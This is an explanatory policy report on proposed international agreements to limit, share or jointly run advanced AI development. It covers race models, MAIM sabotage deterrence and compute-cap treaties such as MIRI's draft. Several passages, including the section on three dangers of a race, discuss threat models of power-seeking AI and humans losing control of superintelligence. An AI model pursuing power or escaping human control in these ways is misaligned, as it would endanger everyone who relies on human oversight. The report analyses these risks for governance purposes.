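# Proposals for International Agreements on Advanced AI: Mutual Limits, Limits on Inequality, and a Shared Development Project

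## What an international agreement on advanced AI would settle

Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements under which states would develop the most capable artificial intelligence together, or slowly, instead of racing to build it first. Some drafts would ban the training of any model above a certain size. Others would put the work in a single laboratory owned by many governments, and a few deal mostly with who collects the income once machines do much of the work that people do now. All are based on the expectation of *transformative AI*, which would change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, but probably faster.

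### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, though definitions vary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses a slightly less demanding definition, a system about as capable as humans on the vast majority of intellectual tasks, which could replace anyone who works remotely. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines "full" AGI as matching top experts in essentially every kind of mental work. Aguirre also mentions a leak about OpenAI's contract with its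 backer Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion in revenue.

The choice of definition would matter a lot in a legal text. A clause that took effect "at AGI" would probably apply earlier under Barnett and Scher's definition than under Aguirre's. Under the commercial definition, it would never apply to a military programme that sells nothing.

*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, instead define it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity as a whole in every strategically relevant activity, including science, the economy and war. An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round faster.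 Barnett and Scher note that this loop could run through software, chip design, chip production or the whole economy. The software version may need no new factories, since better algorithms can run on existing chips, so a state that had promised to buy no more chips could still, in principle, have an intelligence explosion.

*Compute* is the computing power developers use to train or run AI. They count it in chips or in operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for this work, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size. Ten thousand of them at full speed would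 need just under four months, but training would take longer in practice because chips run well below full speed.

### Scarce chips, large data centres, few owners

Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, therefore takes many thousands of advanced chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centres with fast connections and a large supply of electricity. Few organisations can afford such data centres, and even fewer can make the chips.

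The supply chain for AI chips depends on very few companies at nearly every step. Nvidia only designs chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC only manufactures them, according to Fortune (2024). At the time, Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the chips for AI development, and TSMC had a near-monopoly on producing them. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the world's only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, as Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026) reported. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to an undated overview from the research group MacroPolo.

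An AI chip combines logic circuits that calculate, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI, a research group, found that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic. Phones and ordinary computers use the rest of the logic. Memory and packaging were therefore the main bottleneck, and an inspector trying to estimate global AI chip production would learn more from the plants that make them than from the logic factories. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. According to Epoch AI, all three have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

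Ownership of the finished chips is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Their share had fallen and was smaller than that of any one of the top American cloud firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, mostly rely on the cloud firms' machines.

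A plan to control AI through its hardware would leave many chips available to others if it covered only the leading laboratories. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026, when spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year, that much of the world's AI compute was still outside those laboratories.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to a model's ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A version of Qwen3 that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025 came within about two points of Grok 4, an American model released the same month, with roughly a hundredth of the training operations. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but the figure would have to be about 100 times too high for the difference to vanish.

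### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems now do long pieces of technical work on their own. A common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put this at 8 to 12 hours for the best closed models, whose developers keep the trained model private, and said that length was doubling every five and a half months. In February, Bengio and colleagues had given a much lower figure of about half an hour for programming tasks, but they used a stricter test, what AI agents could do reliably. They also reported that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

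According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in AI, with the United States in the lead. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap on general tests now looks smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. This lag depends on release dates. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because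 no stronger open-weight model appeared.

Other measures spread out on both sides of three months:

- On a different index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above three American flagships in October and below only Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted.
- Stanford University's AI Index had already declared the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, when Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent, according to Business Today (2026).
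- Open-weight models in general had lagged closed ones by four months on average in the early part of 2026, by Epoch AI's index.
- In cybersecurity the best open-weight model, also Chinese, was six to seven months behind, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the matter, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

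The gap is about three months on general tests and perhaps six months in the skills that most worry security officials. All the test scores are for public models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a rival government would care about the private models at least as much as the public ones.

### How far, by whom, and for whose benefit

An agreement about this technology has to answer three questions, which are easy to run together.

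An agreement would settle how far and how fast AI development may go by setting a *mutual limit*, a restriction that binds every party. The limit might cap the computation that goes into a model, the model's abilities, or how fast either may increase. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported one such proposal, the "verified slowdown" from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

An international agreement would settle who develops advanced AI. Private companies do now, mostly in two countries. The main alternative is a *shared project*, a development effort that several governments own and oversee, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

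An agreement would settle who gets the gains. The usual method is *benefit sharing*, in which states that do not build advanced AI receive part of its income, its services or the technology. A stricter and much rarer idea is an *inequality cap*, a rule that stops the gap between countries or people from exceeding a set limit. The best-known proposal about the gains is probably the Windfall Clause.

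A treaty could settle any one of these questions and leave the others open. It could cap the size of models without addressing who owns them, or pool all the work in one laboratory without limiting its pace. But the answers constrain each other. If the shared laboratory is to be the only one, everyone outside it faces a limit of zero. Each answer also needs its own form of *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, such as counting chips or auditing income.

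### Treaties and weaker instruments

People use the word "agreement" for at least four things. One is a treaty, which binds states under international law. A treaty usually needs approval at home (in the United States, by two-thirds of the Senate), and it stays in force under later governments unless one of them withdraws.

Governments can also make informal agreements, where they risk only their reputation if they don't comply. In the Bletchley Declaration, which followed a 2023 summit in Britain, they accepted that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" but set no limits. Such agreements can still have effects. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* exists because governments at that summit asked for it.

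Companies also make promises. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. A company can make such a promise quickly and drop it as soon as a competitor pulls ahead.

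Finally, domestic law binds everyone in a country but nobody outside it. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a non-binding Code of Practice, whose signatories, including Google and OpenAI, agree to report serious incidents to an EU office.

For AI, the instruments would have to work together. A treaty binds states, but companies train the models, so each state would need a domestic law to make its own companies comply. A company's promise is also not enough by itself, because it doesn't commit any government or military laboratory.

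### Two rivals and a limit

Suppose advanced AI earns 100 a year in total. State A, the leader, takes 80 and its rival, State B, takes 20. B's planners expect that if both keep going, each will end up with 50, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A now proposes that both stop where they are.

If B signs, it keeps 20 a year permanently. If it refuses, its expected payoff is 50 multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. Signing is better for B only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 60 percent, and only a very frightened government would believe the risk is that high.

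If A adds benefit sharing and gives B 15 of its 80, B has 35, and the risk of catastrophe at which B should sign falls to 30 percent. A keeps 65, which is more than the 50 it would earn if B's forecast were right. But A may have a more optimistic forecast. If it expects to pull ahead and earn 90, it too will sign only if it puts the risk of catastrophe at about 28 percent or more. The two governments can easily hold these forecasts at the same time, even though at most one can come true.

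The figures are invented, and a complete stop is the harshest limit for the state behind. A ceiling at A's present level would let B reach it, and A would then be the one giving something up. What B wants also matters. China's policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, government and many other areas rather than pursue AGI, as the analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026. A state with that aim might value reliable access to good models more than the right to build a superintelligence.

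B can rely on access to advanced AI only if A cannot cut it off in a dispute, so an agreement on access also has to address who develops the systems. Part-ownership of the laboratory would give B some control over the supply, but A would have to show a rival how its best systems work. B's promised share also depends on the limit on development. Without a limit, A could sign the agreement, keep building until it had a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all other states), and then stop providing the share.

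## The race and the fear of a decisive advantage

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". As Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom treats it as a separate question whether the holder would use that power to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making body for the whole world. A rival government would probably have to decide how to respond before it knew what the holder would do.

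A state could reach this position militarily, with weapons or defences that no other state can match, or economically, by growing until everyone else's output was tiny by comparison. A ban on AI weapons would not block the economic route, because it requires no attack.

The case for an agreement usually runs as follows. A lead in AI can become decisive, and rival governments expect that it will. Because they fear coming second, they spend less time on safety. If an agreement binds all of them, none has to fear that another will overtake it, and all can slow down. Each step is open to doubt. But whether a lead can be decisive matters less than it seems to, because governments act on what they expect and could race for an advantage that doesn't exist.

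### Whether a lead can become decisive

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage by military means. A state whose submarines and mobile launchers survive an attack can still destroy the attacker's cities. Some analysts worry that superintelligent AI could find and destroy those submarines and launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could thwart such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are less sure, comparing people who speculate about the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

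In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney gave two other reasons for doubt. AI may improve without sudden jumps, so that no country gets far ahead, and a rival could steal the leader's trained model. The gap of about three months between American and Chinese public models on general tests is consistent with their view. But if progress is speeding up, a lead of a few months can still give the leader much more power. According to Bostrom, a project that starts just behind the leader might be far weaker by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

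The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a dissent that Katja Grace published with her summary, replied that new technologies usually spread. A technology is worth more when more people use it, so a small group with a lead normally sells or leases what it has. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A large state would need a much smaller gain. The United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, would match all other countries combined if it became three times as productive and nobody else improved.

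Tom Davidson examined the economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an analysis he describes as speculative. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. AGI could change this because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew.

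In Davidson's simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output. Output at time *t* is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The bottom of the fraction falls to zero at a definite date, when output would become infinite. Physical limits would stop growth before then, but the approach to that date shows what happens to a lead. On this curve, output is inversely proportional to the time left. Suppose the leader is two years ahead of its rival. When the leader has 20 years left, the rival has 22, and the leader's economy is 10 percent larger. When the leader has two years left, the rival has four, and the leader's economy is twice as large. Five weeks before the leader's date it is about 22 times as large. The lead has been two years throughout.

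Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He also considers several objections that would apply even if it did.

Trade is one obstacle to a single country outgrowing the rest of the world. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could bring the United States to that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Multiplying the US share by eight would give 200 percent, so he presumably multiplied the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's instead. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a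 share of 73 percent. One country's history is weak evidence for the figure. However, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, for example, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch firm knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. Even then, the leader's share of world output would be unchanged, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

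The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. The leader has to discover things that everyone else can copy, and Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had invented. He expects AI to spread the same way. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad, for example to German manufacturers, and the new robots would then be built in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

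Such a lead might not last, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could first claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that took most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

### What governments expect

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race would come from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Some politicians talk this way. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to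 acquire AGI.

The evidence about China is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. American policy is also inconsistent, as Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions.

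If this is right, China has not begun the sprint to superintelligence that an agreement might aim to stop. That could make such an agreement easier to sign, since China would give up less. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. There could also be secret programmes that public statements would not reveal.

### How competition cuts into safety

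*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race makes AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

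A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much capability matters. When μ is high, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, they will all choose the same *s*, and each will have a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ from the cut. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at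 *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Two bitter enemies with μ = 1 would choose *s* = ½, which gives an even chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. If enmity is total (*e* = 1) and the lead is 0.1, the leader sets its safety at 0.1 and accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

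In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks and strong ones can afford to be careful. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 (skill matters more) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 (less enmity) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

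The risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The effect of learning about a rival's capability depends on how hostile the teams are. Among bitter enemies with μ = 2, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent, because a strong leader that would otherwise have felt safe can now see a close competitor. When the teams are less hostile, the same knowledge lowers the risk. Adding competitors usually raises it. With five bitter enemies and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is at least 60 percent in all three versions of the model.

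In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a parameter they call decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 50. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, with high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning too little, and rivals who find that their capabilities are far apart compete less.

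They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik's launch in 1957, by contrast, showed everyone what the Soviets could do. The two sides were close, and the Americans put a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

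Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is true, and nobody can measure decisiveness in AI. But the result matters for any agreement that relies on openness, because each side learns from inspections how close the other is. If the limits then collapse, two hostile and evenly matched states could be in more danger than if they had never inspected each other.

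Fear also doesn't make every laggard reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Whether binding both sides removes the fear

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that, without an agreement, even a very large shared danger would not stop a race. Suppose a rival is going to deploy AGI anyway, and that any deployment has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. A state that deploys first can expect 80 percent of the prize minus 20 percent of the harm from the catastrophe, while a state that waits can expect no prize and the same 20 percent of the harm. The expected harm is the same either way, so deploying first is better by 80 percent of the prize,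 however terrible the catastrophe would be.

In Tan's full model, states also choose when to deploy as the value of the technology changes, but the same cancellation occurs. The result is a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan proposes sharing the prize, which would make coming second less bad, and imposing liability, which would make an unsafe deployment expensive for whoever carries it out. Because no court could collect damages after an extinction, liability would have to deter states in advance.

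The cancellation assumes that the rival will race whatever happens. In a 2025 model for the research organisation RAND, which Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon looked at states that have not yet started racing and can still choose restraint. They found that mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is greater than the advantage of moving first, because neither state then gains by racing while the other holds back. An agreement could therefore work by changing what each state expects the other to do, even if it did not make the technology safer.

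Signing an agreement won't change those expectations unless each side also believes it would notice a breakout (a secret or open return to development beyond the limits) in time to respond. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size.

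Even under a limit on AI development, a country may still be able to gain a decisive advantage through economic growth. If the permitted AI were good enough to speed up growth, the country with the largest economy could keep pulling ahead without breaking any rule, so some proposals would cap growth as well.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The most familiar is losing. At most one state can win, and a government that starts a race because it is ahead may still fall behind.

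A race could also lead to war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state falling behind might hand part of its nuclear decision-making to machines, as the Soviet Union did to some extent with its "dead hand" system. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A state might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The authors think this is unlikely while superintelligence is only a theory, because it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, but much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan would be an obvious place for a crisis because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

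Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AGI could end with people losing control of the technology altogether. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would leave less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. The least cautious developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey that the authors cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The survey is old for this field and records only opinions, but it shows that the worry extends beyond a few activists.

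Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it but more likely to build it carelessly. If they became convinced of the risk, they might invest more in safety, or more seriously consider bombing a rival's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues are not confident that a treaty would solve the problem. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on hardware that many people can get. They put more hope in shared safety research. Each country would have a selfish reason to share its work, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

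### The case for winning

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly for safety. He reasoned that a country with "a healthy lead" could use some of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, which would be impossible with a rival close behind. He also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He thought the United States could reach superintelligence first and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

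The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so a larger lead means a safer winner. But in the model that lead comes from skill, which is fixed at the start. A state that widens its lead by neglecting safety gives up the safety it hoped the lead would protect, and a real rival would probably speed up in response. The present lead of a few months would also allow only a few months of extra caution.

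Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's plan, which seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses. A monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. And a lead makes the world safer only if the government that holds it wants to use it to improve safety. They find little sign that the Trump administration does. These objections do not answer Aschenbrenner's worry about a permanent dictatorship, however, and an agreement that froze the balance of power would not by itself protect anyone from dictatorship at home.

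### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to prevent a race without relying on a treaty or on one state winning. They describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Since every state knows this, none makes the attempt. They want this deterrent partly because officials who fear defeat might otherwise accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI.

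The strategy depends on frontier training needing huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep the threat credible, states would watch each other's projects, prepare ways to sabotage them and tell each other what they would not tolerate. They would also build data centres in remote places, where an attack would not kill civilians.

Wildeford and Delaney reply that nuclear deterrence works because a missile launch is unmistakable and the response is almost certain to get through. AI development has no such clear signal, because a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, and its rivals might not see all of them. Sabotage might only delay a project, since a state can rebuild a data centre or train its models elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also not be believable. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer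 a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

In a comment under their article, someone who is apparently a co-author of the MAIM paper proposes a red line: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter writes that this would probably take months and that other states could detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) casts doubt on detection. Spies can count chips and data centres, but an important advance may come from a new algorithm. The low-cost model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or it could see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and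 attack for no reason. Better spying might not help much, because a spy who can check on a rival's progress can often steal the results too.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect even a working system of deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making AI easier to develop. They do not reject deterrence outright, since it could buy time for safety research and a race, like deterrence, raises the risk of escalation.

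In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Such resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain easy to damage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government that wanted to preserve this vulnerability might need better verification, a treaty with its rival on red lines, and a willingness to leave its own AI projects open to attack.

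## Halting development at a compute limit

Deterrence by sabotage requires a threshold that every state can recognize and none may cross. A *compute limit* is an attempt to set one by treaty. It bans training AI with more than a stated amount of computation, whatever the resulting model could do.

### Why drafters count operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit what AI models can do than the compute used to train them. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. They can calculate the number of training operations in advance from the number of chips, the chips' speed and the length of the run, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

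However, the computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its abilities. Researchers can use "scaling laws" to predict from that computation how well the model will guess the next piece of text. But nobody can reliably infer real-world abilities from that prediction, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, either through further training, called *post-training*, or by letting it work longer on each question. MIRI accepts that any figure is a gamble, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence.

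The first compute threshold to take effect was in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump later revoked the order.

### The 2023 treaty and later limits

Miotti (2023) drafted an early treaty of this kind, with two thresholds, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban all systems, military and civilian, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. Between that level and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they needed. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

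Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as training. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later draft, so the treaty would have outlawed a popular product. The treaty also leaves much of the enforcement for later. States would report their own hardware and negotiate "in good faith" about creating an agency to check on them.

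Later proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which name a limit above which training would be illegal. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would not have stopped anyone in 2025, when the largest runs had probably just passed 10²⁶. The computation used in such runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate it would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ in about 17 months.

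### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest of the four limits comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a complete treaty text of fifteen articles. Members may not develop superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the working rules cover training runs, chips and research. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

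An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its members are at first just the United States and China, and each member has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Its director-general can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 states that made most decisions by majority vote.

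The smaller council reflects who has power in AI, but it would let either government block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such inspections need the consent of the whole council. The earlier version required only a majority. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

The training rules have three thresholds:

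- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- For models that exist before the agreement takes effect, further training above 10²³ operations is illegal.
- Any run above 10²² operations needs permission. The developer must open its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

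Smaller runs need no approval. The technical body can make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for things like self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

When the draft appeared, some good models had already been trained with more computation than the upper limit allowed. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect.

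The rules on hardware cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state must find these clusters, gather them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them, which it then updates at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, but they need approval to move them. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. The technical body would coordinate the tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off.

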